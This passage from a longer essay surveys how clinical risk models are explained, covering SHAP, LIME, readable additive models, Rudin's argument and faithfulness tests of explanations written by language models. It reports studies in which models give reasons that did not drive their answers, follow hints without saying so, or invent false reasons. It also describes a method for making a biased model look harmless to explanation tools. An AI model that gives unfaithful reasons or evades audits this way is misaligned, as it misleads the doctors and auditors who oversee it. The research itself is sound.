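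LIME and SHAP can disagree about the patient with a 30% score. Suppose LIME makes copies of her record without frequent admissions (13% predicted risk), without low albumin (20%) and without either (9%). If LIME gives the last copy no weight because it differs too much from her record, the fitted sum attributes 17 points to admissions and 10 to albumin. If it weights her record and the three copies equally, the sum attributes 14 and 7, as SHAP does, but puts her own risk at 28.5% instead of 30%. Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME for setting such weights by rule of thumb, and they derived the weights that make this kind of fit reproduce the Shapley values exactly.

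Defenders of these methods can fairly say that neither answer is wrong. The 17 is how much the score would fall if only the admissions were removed, and the 14 is their share of the score's rise above average. But a doctor who sees "admissions: 17" on one screen and "admissions: 14" on another has no way to know that. With hundreds of inputs, the two methods can also rank the inputs differently, so the doctor may check the wrong thing first.

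Software produces a *counterfactual explanation* by searching for the smallest change to the inputs, by some measure of distance, that would move the score across the threshold. The developer can exclude inputs that nobody can alter, such as age. If the hospital flags patients above 15%, this patient's counterfactual is "without frequent admissions, the score would be 13%". With normal albumin instead, her score would be 20% and she would still be flagged. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to find which factors count for and against a classification, so one explanation method can use the output of another.

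Software can find a *rule-based explanation* by fixing one condition, varying all the other inputs and checking how often the patient's predicted risk stays above 15%. It adds conditions until the risk nearly always stays above that threshold. Here one condition, frequent admissions, is enough, because the model then predicts 20% or 30%, depending on albumin, and flags her either way.

The clinicians who compared these formats slightly preferred attributions, but the formats are useful for different purposes. A rule is easy to check against the next patient, and a counterfactual shows how close the decision was. Neither includes albumin here, although albumin accounts for a third of the rise in her score.

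### The same information in several columns

Hospital records often hold the same fact in several places. Suppose the record also has a column for days spent in hospital last year, and that either column alone gives the model as much information as both together. In each order, whichever of the two comes first gets the credit, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over all the orders gives the results below.

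| Columns holding the admissions information | Points for each of them | Points for low albumin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | about 3 | 8.8 |

The patient's score is 30% in every row. With one admissions column, admissions get twice as much credit as albumin. With two, albumin gets more credit than either admissions column, and with four, it gets nearly three times as much as any of them.

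This can hide a spurious predictor. Suppose the strong input is a booked chemotherapy stay, in a dataset where planned returns count as readmissions. The booking could appear as a ward code, a drug order, a clinic appointment and a billing code. A doctor reading the chart would see low albumin at the top and four small bars below it, and might reasonably conclude that the model was responding mostly to poor nutrition. If the screen showed only the top few inputs, some of the four might not appear.

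Developers can fix this by treating related columns as one player, which combines the four small bars into one large one. But they have to know which columns belong together. Four codes describing the same appointment are easy to group, but it's harder to recognize that a home address, an insurance plan and a preferred pharmacy all show that a patient lives near another hospital.

### Choosing what to compare the patient with

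An attribution explains why a patient's score differs from a reference point, usually the average over a group of patients, so the choice of group can change the explanation. Compared with all discharges, the invented patient gets 14 points for admissions and 7 for albumin. On a ward where everyone has frequent admissions, the average score might be 20%, and all 10 points of the difference would then go to albumin and none to admissions. A case manager choosing between patients on that ward would probably find the second version more useful, because it shows what sets this patient apart. Either version misleads someone who doesn't know which group the software used for comparison.

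*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens when the reference point is badly wrong. The study tested "transparency-dependent autonomy", a rule that lets a system act without review at a lower level of trust if its explanations are better. Three physicians rated 50 explanations from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Almost every explanation listed the patient's sodium as increasing the risk, whatever the sodium level was.

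The model was a logistic regression, so if the inputs are independent, the correct SHAP attribution for each one is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The software had multiplied the weight by the raw value instead. Suppose the weight for sodium is 0.02 and the average sodium is 139. A patient with a sodium of 130 should get 0.02 × (130 − 139) = −0.18, a small reduction in risk on the model's internal scale. The faulty method gives 0.02 × 130 = +2.6, a large increase. Because no patient's sodium is close to zero, the faulty method shows a large increase for every patient when the weight is positive.

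Checking that the attributions add up to the score wouldn't catch this mistake, because raw values multiplied by their weights also add up to the model's output once the regression's constant is included. These products are correct attributions for a comparison with an impossible patient whose sodium, temperature and blood pressure are all zero.

The explanations had other faults, such as describing normal temperatures as fever, and the physicians rated their usefulness at an average of 2.07 out of 5. The physicians knew each patient's outcome and whether the model had been right, which may have affected their ratings. An automated measure of explanation quality gave its highest scores to the group of explanations with the lowest possible usefulness rating, 1 out of 5, because it rewarded text that repeated the names of the inputs.

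A defender would call this a programming error, and Yu and colleagues plan to regenerate the explanations with centered values. A simple test would have caught the error, because a patient with average values for every input should get attributions of zero. Still, a person could have read this model directly from its weights, and the fault lay entirely in the software meant to explain it.

### Impossible patients and hidden bias

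When SHAP fills gaps with other patients' values, it can create records that no real patient could have, such as a two-day stay with twelve days of inpatient antibiotics. The model had no such patients in its training data, so its predictions for them are unreliable, but SHAP includes these predictions in the average like any others. The more closely the inputs depend on one another, the more of these records SHAP creates.

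The software can instead fill the gaps only from patients who resemble this one. That avoids impossible records, but SHAP can then credit a variable that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses the number of past admissions but not the number of ambulance journeys. Patients with many ambulance journeys usually have many admissions, so knowing about the journeys changes the expected score, and SHAP credits the journeys for that change. Someone looking for spurious predictors could then investigate a column that the model never uses.

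Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit the artificial records these methods generate by altering real ones. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. They then trained a second model to tell real records from artificial ones, so that the combined system could use the biased model for real people and a harmless one for artificial records. Because LIME and SHAP learn about a model mainly from artificial records, they could produce innocent-looking explanations for a system that still decided by race or gender for real people. Later researchers have worked on defenses, including *SHLIME* (2025).

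Hospitals seldom have reason to suspect a vendor of this. Anyone who compares real patients' scores by race or gender can also see the bias, since the system still discriminates against real people. The experiment's more important implication is that, even for models that aren't built to deceive, an explanation can depend heavily on how the model treats patients who don't exist, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

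### Reasons written by language models

Some newer systems explain their predictions in prose. In one arrangement, an ordinary model makes the prediction, SHAP produces the attributions, and a language model turns them into a paragraph. In another, a language model reads the record, estimates the risk and writes the reasons itself.

The first arrangement leaves less room for error. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a language model that received only the predicted probabilities and SHAP results and was instructed not to add diagnoses or causal claims. The paper still warns that such models can make unsupported statements. In *NEURON* (2026), written explanations covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution and scored 0.79 for how well they made sense of a case, against 0.27 for the raw SHAP output. Prose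 can evidently be much easier to follow while keeping most of the content.

The remaining errors could still matter a great deal. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested how accurately language models put SHAP results into words. Every model reported at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset. They made more mistakes about direction on German loan data, where some facts that sound bad, such as a "critical" credit history, had counted in the applicant's favor. Sometimes a model's output reflected its learned associations instead of the SHAP result. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a rejection, some models generated a false reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 correctly handled most of the cases behind the smaller models' uneven errors.

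The best clue that a predictor is spurious is often that it changes the risk score in an unexpected direction. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowered the patient's predicted risk, and a doctor might notice that something was wrong. A language model writing the explanation could reverse this effect to match the usual association between asthma and higher risk. The explanation would then seem sensible even though the score was faulty.

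A language model that isn't given the attributions may completely miss what drove the score. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) found that a language model's explanations of another model's predictions usually pointed in the right direction but matched the SHAP results only modestly. Splitting the task into steps made the explanations more readable, but they still didn't reliably identify the inputs that had mattered most.

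Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, trained a language model to predict 30-day readmission among intensive care patients and explain its predictions in writing. Their data could not be used to separate planned readmissions from unplanned ones. On its own, the language model had an AUC of 0.506, barely better than guessing. They then converted each explanation into 384 numbers and gave these to a second model, along with the first model's prediction and data such as vital signs and diagnosis codes. The second model had an AUC of 0.845, which fell to about 0.70 without the written explanations.

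The text therefore affected the final score, but probably not in the way a doctor would assume from reading it. A complex medication regimen is a reason to expect a lower risk of readmission in one of the two printed samples and a higher risk in the other. A SHAP analysis of the second model attributed 59.3% of the influence to the numbers derived from the language model's output, and clinicians cannot check those numbers against a chart.

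### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the model's answer. The usual test is to remove something the explanation cites, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

When language models answer medical exam questions, the reasoning they state usually doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Removing a single step of the stated reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

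Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed clinical concepts from the question. Across six models, removing a concept that the model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

These tests probably make the explanations look worse than they are. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing one step, as the first study did, can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere. If a patient has fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray, removing the cough won't change a diagnosis of pneumonia, but a doctor could still honestly cite it. Redundancy could also explain why correct answers did worse, since easy questions tend to have several clues that support the same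 answer.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoided part of this problem by checking the models' reasoning as well as their answers. They changed clinically important details in exam questions and tested 14 models, most of them small. In 72.9% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", for instance, one model still explained how to treat the acute form. Two clinicians judged the original answer defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was often acceptable, but an explanation that describes the wrong patient is harder to excuse.

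An explanation can also leave out the most important factor. For one question described in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than anything else, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

Defenders have better evidence from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including some about heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Other language models acted as observers and made predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors (a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% would remove a third). They also helped more than explanations written by a different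 model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains information another model can't supply. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

Systems built to cite specific values from a patient's record have done better in removal tests. The language model in *TRIAGE* (2026) writes an argument for each possible outcome, such as death or survival in intensive care, before it estimates the risk. In a test on 1,000 patients, erasing the measurements it had cited for its predicted outcome changed its predictions sharply, while erasing the same number of random measurements made almost no difference. Only 1.3% of its explanations cited something not in the record.

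*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Cedar, which lists the chart values behind each prediction. Of the 70,246 values it cited, only 4 failed to match the chart. Hiding a patient's ten most important cited values changed the predicted risk by an average of 32 percentage points, about five times as much as hiding ten random values. Random values are an easy comparison, though, because models tend to cite abnormal results, which would matter more than random normal ones even if the model had written its reasons after making the prediction. A stricter test would compare cited results with equally abnormal ones that the model left out.

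Cedar predicted diabetes outcomes better than conventional models overall, but it predicted readmission less accurately than they did on a separate set of adult intensive care records. A hospital that chose Cedar for its explanations might therefore lose some accuracy, which post-hoc explanation is supposed to prevent.

Cedar's explanations also gave little warning when it was wrong. Two pediatric endocrinologists read its evidence and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing its predicted risk or the outcome. Cedar had been wrong in 31. In 29 of those, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion, and in 24 both did. The specialists saw only what Cedar had cited, whereas a doctor on the ward would have the rest of the chart and could talk to the patient.

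## The case for models that can be read directly

If people can read a model directly, they don't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it. Supporters of such models usually start with a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients would die of pneumonia.

### The pneumonia project

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to estimate, before admission, each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and they were the obvious candidates for a clinical trial.

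The researchers were also testing a program that derives if-then rules from data. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

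The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It knew several ways to fix this, such as dropping the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients, but it had noticed the problem only because it could read the rules. The networks were more accurate, so they might also contain harmful patterns that the rules had missed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home.

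The team therefore chose logistic regression. It too had a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error, because the asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care. People who would rather rely on testing reply that a more targeted test could have caught it. The model was wrong only for deciding who should get intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get.

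A later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, 2005), concluded instead that researchers should seek the highest predictive performance possible. The team built 11 models from the records of 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 more. A neural network was again the best, this time at predicting death or severe complications. Inpatient care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care, and the team estimated that even small gains in accuracy would significantly improve quality and cost.

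That is a fair point against choosing a weaker model just because people can read it. But the gains would appear only if the predictions stayed correct once hospitals acted on them, and the predictions for asthma patients would not have stayed correct.

The asthma story has a gap, too, because the team inferred what the neural networks had learned without looking inside them. Developers today could run SHAP on such a network and would probably see asthma lowering the predicted risk. The team also didn't choose the readable model that exposed the problem. A hospital could similarly train a readable model to search its data for misleading patterns, then use a black box for the scores. Like the pneumonia team, it would still have to wonder what the black box had learned that the readable model had not.

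### A model made of graphs

Caruana and his colleagues wanted a model about as accurate as a neural network that people could still read and repair. They used a *generalized additive model with pairwise interactions*, or GA2M:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's predicted risk, and the left side is the *log-odds*, the scale logistic regression uses. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ depends on one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two, such as age and cancer. Each fⱼ can have any shape in a GA2M, whereas in logistic regression it must be a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount. Because no function uses more than two inputs, people can view each one as a curve or a heat map.

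The software fits the single-input functions first. It builds them from boosted trees, like part of the Baltimore score, but each tree can use only one input, so all the trees that use age add up to one age curve. It then ranks pairs of inputs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors and adds the best ones. Cross-validation, repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data, determines how many pairs to keep. The software repeats the fitting on random resamples of the patients, averages the results and uses their spread to draw error bars. Finally, it shifts every function so that its average over the training patients is zero and a positive value means a higher risk than the baseline. Later papers call this kind of model an *explainable boosting machine*.

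Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 9,847 patients from the pneumonia project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pairs. The age curve is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from 66 and levels off in the late eighties. The heart rate curve looked odd because it did not distinguish between patients with rates from 40 to 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that the data contained no recorded rates in that range. Staff had apparently considered them normal, and the database coded them as zero, along with rates nobody had measured. In total, 91% of patients had a heart rate coded as zero.

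Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in this model. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, a pattern that no one on the project had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

### Editing a term

An expert can delete the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero, or redraw it. Suppose the term is −0.3 for patients with asthma and a physician changes it to +0.3. A patient with asthma whose predicted risk was 8% would then have a predicted risk of about 14%, and the scores of patients without asthma would stay the same. Fixing a neural network usually means retraining it, which can change everyone's scores.

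Caruana advises developers to keep suspicious inputs in the model. If they removed the asthma column before training, the model could pick up much of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to recognize. Keeping the column should collect most of the effect in one term that an expert can edit.

But no data can confirm that +0.3 is correct. To find out how asthma patients with pneumonia would do at home, doctors would have to send them home, which would be unethical. The edited model may also score worse on existing patients, because it overestimates the risk of people who went to intensive care and survived, so a hospital that chose between the two versions by AUC could pick the dangerous, unedited one.

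Someone editing a readmission model would face similar choices. If predicted risk fell with distance from the hospital because distant patients are readmitted to hospitals nearer home, the editor could flatten that curve. Deciding how to redraw the curve for earlier emergency visits would be much harder, because it reflects both illness and access to care.

### A readmission model with 4,456 terms

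The same 2015 paper applied the method to 30-day readmission at a large hospital. The researchers trained the model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Within 30 days, 8.91% of patients returned. The model used 3,956 inputs per patient, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The GA2M ranked patients about as well as the best black-box model in the comparison.

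The model had 4,456 terms, far too many to print, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. For Patient 2, whose predicted risk was 92.64%, all six were drugs from the last hospital stay. The last column below starts from the average risk of 8.9% and adds these terms one at a time.

| Drug | Main use here | Added to the log-odds | Risk so far |
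|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisone | Suppresses the immune system | 0.3334 | 12.0% |
| Etoposide | Chemotherapy | 0.3144 | 15.8% |
| Mesna | Accompanies chemotherapy | 0.2536 | 19.4% |
| Doxorubicin | Chemotherapy | 0.2451 | 23.5% |
| Dexamethasone | Suppresses the immune system | 0.2102 | 27.5% |
| Ondansetron | Treats nausea from chemotherapy | 0.1830 | 31.3% |

The six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.54, or about 4.7. (The paper states that they triple the odds, which is too low.) The average patient's odds are 0.0891 / 0.9109, or about 0.098. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.456, which is a risk of about 31%.

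Raising the predicted readmission risk from 8.9% to 92.64% requires the log-odds to rise by 4.86, and the six terms supply only about a third of that increase. The rest comes from terms that the printed list leaves out. A doctor who saw this list beside a score of 93% could easily think that six cancer-related drugs explained it, when on their own they would leave the risk below 50%.

The list for Patient 3 is even less informative. It gives six reasons for a higher risk, starting with endometrial cancer, but the predicted risk is 8.73%, slightly below average. Terms that lowered the risk must have canceled all six.

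A short list from a readable model can therefore be as incomplete as one from SHAP. But every number on it is an actual part of the calculation, and a doctor with enough time could look up the others, which Duke's staff could not have done with Epic's score.

A readable model can also split one fact among several terms, as SHAP does. Patient 1's top four terms count all inpatient visits and those in the past 12, six and three months. They contribute between 0.21 and 0.31 each, or 1.11 together. Anyone can see that these four terms belong together, but it would take a clinician to notice that all six of Patient 2's terms probably describe a single course of chemotherapy.

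Caruana and colleagues suggest that Patient 2's cancer may not be responding and that the patient is therefore getting aggressive treatment. The patient may instead have already been booked for the next chemotherapy stay. The paper describes the outcome as all-cause readmission and doesn't mention excluding planned stays. If the data included them, the model's drug terms were partly predicting the hospital's own schedule. Someone reading the terms could notice this possibility but couldn't confirm it, because the terms would look the same in either case.

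### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such decisions should not depend on black-box models at all, even when the models come with explanations. She gives several reasons.

Cynthia Rudin's best-known argument for models that can be read directly concerns whether an explanation is faithful to the black box it explains. If an explanation matched the black box for every patient, it would amount to the same model, and the hospital could use it instead. Any other explanation must be wrong for some patients. If it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor who doesn't know which patients those are has reason to doubt it for all of them.

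This argument is convincing for local surrogates, which imitate the black box and can get its output wrong. It is less convincing for attributions, which can add up exactly to the patient's score and mainly leave out how the inputs interact. Patient 2's list leaves out two-thirds of the increase, but that is an omission, not an error. A better version of the argument is that a doctor cannot check an attribution against the black box, whereas anyone can check a GA2M's terms against its score.

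Rudin also argues that people can't sensibly combine a black-box score with other information. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A ward doctor using a black-box readmission score has the same difficulty when a patient's daughter has just started helping at home, because the doctor can't tell whether the score already includes that help. With LACE, the doctor can see that help at home isn't one of the four inputs.

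A third reason is that bad data can easily get into complicated models. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, well over half of all forms contain at least one error. Hospital software copies most inputs from the record automatically, so typing errors matter less, but a wrong diagnosis code is just as hard to spot among the Baltimore score's 382 inputs.

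According to Rudin, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offenses predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS in data from Broward County, Florida. She thinks courts keep buying COMPAS partly because nobody can charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS and Epic's model at Duke would also be readable if their owners published them, so the obstacle to reading models like these is commercial.

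Rudin concedes that good readable models take more work. The software that produced the three rules searches for the model that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem because there are so many possible lists. Point scores pose a similar problem, since the points have to be whole numbers. Rounding regression weights, as the developers of LACE did, is a shortcut that Rudin says tends to cost accuracy. She recommends software that searches directly for the best whole-number points.

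She also proposes two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could adopt the second rule on its own by asking its vendor how accurate the product is compared with a well-built point score on the hospital's own patients.

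### Why many models may be equally good

Rudin's position depends on readable models being accurate enough, and since 2019 she and her colleagues have tried to explain why they often should be. Their explanation builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the *Rashomon effect*. Breiman nevertheless believed that accurate models generally had to be complex.

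Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's own observation undermines that belief. She starts with noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two patients with the same record go home, and one returns because she fell on the stairs, which no model can predict from the record. A very flexible model may fit such accidents in the training data and then do badly on new patients, so developers have to choose from simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. If there are enough good models, and simple ones can closely imitate complex ones, then some of the good models are probably simple.

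Readmission fits the first condition well, since even good models predict it poorly. Rudin contrasts such problems with recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the right answer doesn't vary by chance and huge neural networks do far better than simple models.

The second condition is less certain for newer readmission models. A simple model can imitate a complex one when both use a table of ages, diagnoses and test results, but it isn't clear that it could when the complex model reads doctors' notes. The outcome is just as noisy, but interpreting a paragraph is the kind of task where Rudin agrees that large networks excel.

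*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, argues that if noise alone makes it likely that a good simple model exists, governments can know this before anyone has collected data, and could require interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. This gives a hospital good reason to try a simple model first, but the hospital still has to measure whether that model is accurate enough.

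The Rashomon effect also causes a problem for people who read models. If twenty different models predict readmission equally well, each has its own list of important inputs, and the hospital sees only the list from the model it chose. That list accurately describes the model but may be a poor guide to why patients come back. Rudin accepts this and prefers methods that examine many good models together to learn which inputs matter in the world.

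### Whether anyone can review all the terms

Rudin and Caruana mean different things by a readable model. Rudin's examples fit on an index card, and she cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. Caruana's GA2M has 4,456 terms, so it is readable only in the sense that a person could look at any one of them.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, tried reviewing an entire model, which predicted which patients leaving intensive care at a German university hospital would return to it or die within three days. The software chose 80 single-input terms and five two-input terms from 1,423 possible inputs, using data from 15,589 stays. Two senior physicians and the model's developer went through the graphs for all 85 terms in four hours.

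The team found problems with 33 terms and removed 18. Ten of the 18 were too hard to interpret, six reflected quirks of the data and six contradicted medical knowledge; some had more than one fault. The most useful discovery was that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting in 2019, so the curves the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied. The team removed five of those curves. Removing the 18 terms did not reduce the model's AUC.

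At that pace, reviewing 4,456 terms would take more than 200 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, since a few usually matter a great deal and most matter very little. If the terms are sorted by average importance, one with a mistake that severely affects a small group could rank low, as might happen with the asthma term if few patients had asthma. They also suggest sorting by each term's largest effect on any patient, which would help find such cases.

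A hospital could instead limit the number of terms before the review, as the German team did, but the discarded inputs may be the ones that would have exposed a problem. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have removed important confounders (factors that influence both an input and the outcome), in which case the reviewers could not have noticed them.

The reviewers had trouble with judgment as well as time. Most curves looked at least slightly wrong, and the team found it hard to decide which were bad enough to remove. They expected another team would have chosen differently. They removed all five pairs because nobody could work out what they meant clinically. The reviewers also tended to trust the software more when a term was harder to understand, which defeats the purpose of a review. They had planned to flag any term that reproduced unfair differences in care,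 but flagged none. There may have been none to flag, or the reviewers may have missed them, since a curve based on unequal access to care can look medically sensible.

Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller model in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*. It uses five rules to predict returns to intensive or medium care within seven days at a Dutch hospital, with an AUC of 0.705. One rule assigns a 22.3% risk to patients with high urea and fast breathing. Another assigns 13.1% to patients who had at least six potassium measurements on the first day and were not admitted after heart or chest surgery. A reader can see immediately that the second rule depends on how often staff measure potassium, and that it could fail if the unit changed its testing routine.

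Reading these five rules would not reveal one possible problem, though. The hospital's data did not show which patients had orders against resuscitation or intubation, and none of the rules includes these orders. Yang and colleagues warn that such patients will not return to intensive care, so very sick people may have been counted as successes.

### Terms that shift when the inputs change

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining a GA2M would change the graphs for other inputs correlated with it. If Patient 1's hospital dropped three of the four columns that count inpatient visits and retrained the model, the curve for the remaining column would probably become much steeper, although nothing about the patients had changed.

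A review is still useful because the graphs describe exactly what the current model does. But the hospital has to repeat the review after each retraining, since a term that was harmless last year may no longer be.

It also makes editing riskier than the asthma example suggests. Caruana gives the example of an input that should have a weight of 10 but appears in the model twice. The two weights could be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or even 100 and −90, and the model would make the same predictions. If a reviewer deletes the −90 because it looks absurd, the total weight rises from 10 to 100 and the model becomes much worse.

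The effect of a single input can be moved into a pair term without changing any prediction. For example, the age curve can become part of the graph of age and cancer. The GA2M software reduces this risk by fitting the single-input terms first and then fitting the pair terms only to what is left. The terms for two strongly correlated inputs can still partly cancel each other, so anyone who deletes a term should check how the scores of real patients change.

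### Misreading a readable term

Doctors can read individual graphs fairly well. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked doctors whether statements about such graphs were true. The doctors' answers were correct 83% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy depended on how complicated the graph was.

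Working out how a term affects a patient's risk is harder. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan the weights of logistic models with just two inputs. Most could tell whether changing an input would raise or lower the output, but few could tell by how much, even when given four sizes to choose from. They did far better with a version whose terms added directly to the probability.

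The same change in log-odds shifts the probability by different amounts, depending on the patient's starting risk. Prednisone's 0.3334 would raise an average patient's readmission risk from 8.9% to 12.0%, and would raise a 50% risk to about 58%. Removing it would lower Patient 2's risk from 92.6% to 90.0%. A doctor can't see these differences from a screen that shows "prednisone: 0.33", but software could easily convert log-odds to probabilities.

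People are also tempted to explain what they see in a clear graph. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They stress that both jumps could also be due to chance or other variables. The physicians who reviewed the German intensive care model also tended to invent explanations without clear evidence.

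Some of these jumps do reflect how patients are treated. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions* describes additive models from a historical pneumonia cohort in which risk changed abruptly at certain values of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors often begin treatment when a result crosses a round number, so patients just below it can fare worse than slightly sicker patients just above it. Someone who read the curve as biology would conclude that a higher value is sometimes healthier, the same mistake as with asthma but in a laboratory test that few people would think to question.

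Rudin argues that interpretable models don't need to be causal to be useful. Past crimes help predict future crimes without causing them, and past admissions help predict readmission in the same way. A doctor who remembers that a predictor may not be a cause can safely use either a readable model or a bare score. The risk of mistaking a predictor for a cause is probably greater with a readable model, because a score of 93% alone doesn't suggest that stopping prednisone would help.

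### A test for whether a model is explainable

People often call regressions and decision trees explainable without checking whether anyone can explain the particular model. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test in which someone has to divide the model into parts, state what each part does and give evidence for it. They then have to do the same for how the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the explanation and use it for its purpose.

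Large models tend to fail at the second step, explaining the model as a whole. In a regression with 10,000 inputs, it is easy to state what each weight does, but saying that all 10,000 contributions add up, while true, tells the reader almost nothing. Sorting the inputs into meaningful groups might work, if such groups exist.

Merry and colleagues applied their test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The model has 12 predictors and three interactions. They explained each predictor, sorted the predictors into four groups, including demographics and treatments, and described how the groups combine. They wrote this explanation for academics who work with predictive models, so a version for patients would need its own check.

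Almost any clinical audience could probably understand LACE. The GA2M for readmission has a graph for every term, but someone would still have to sort its 4,456 terms into groups that clinicians recognize, such as earlier visits or chemotherapy, and show how the groups add up. Merry and colleagues drafted their explanation of PREDICT with generative AI and then checked it by hand. The same approach could speed up the sorting for a larger model, but people would still have to check the results.

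The test checks only whether an explanation is true of the model. Merry and colleagues point out that a model can be explainable and still be wrong about the world. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would pass, since anyone can state what it does and confirm it. To see that the rule was dangerous, someone also had to know where hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma.

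## The case for relying on tests instead of explanations

Some philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers think we should judge a risk score as doctors judge a drug, by whether it works in practice, instead of asking for explanations. On this view, an uninterpretable model that has passed good tests deserves more trust than an interpretable one that hasn't been tested this way.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

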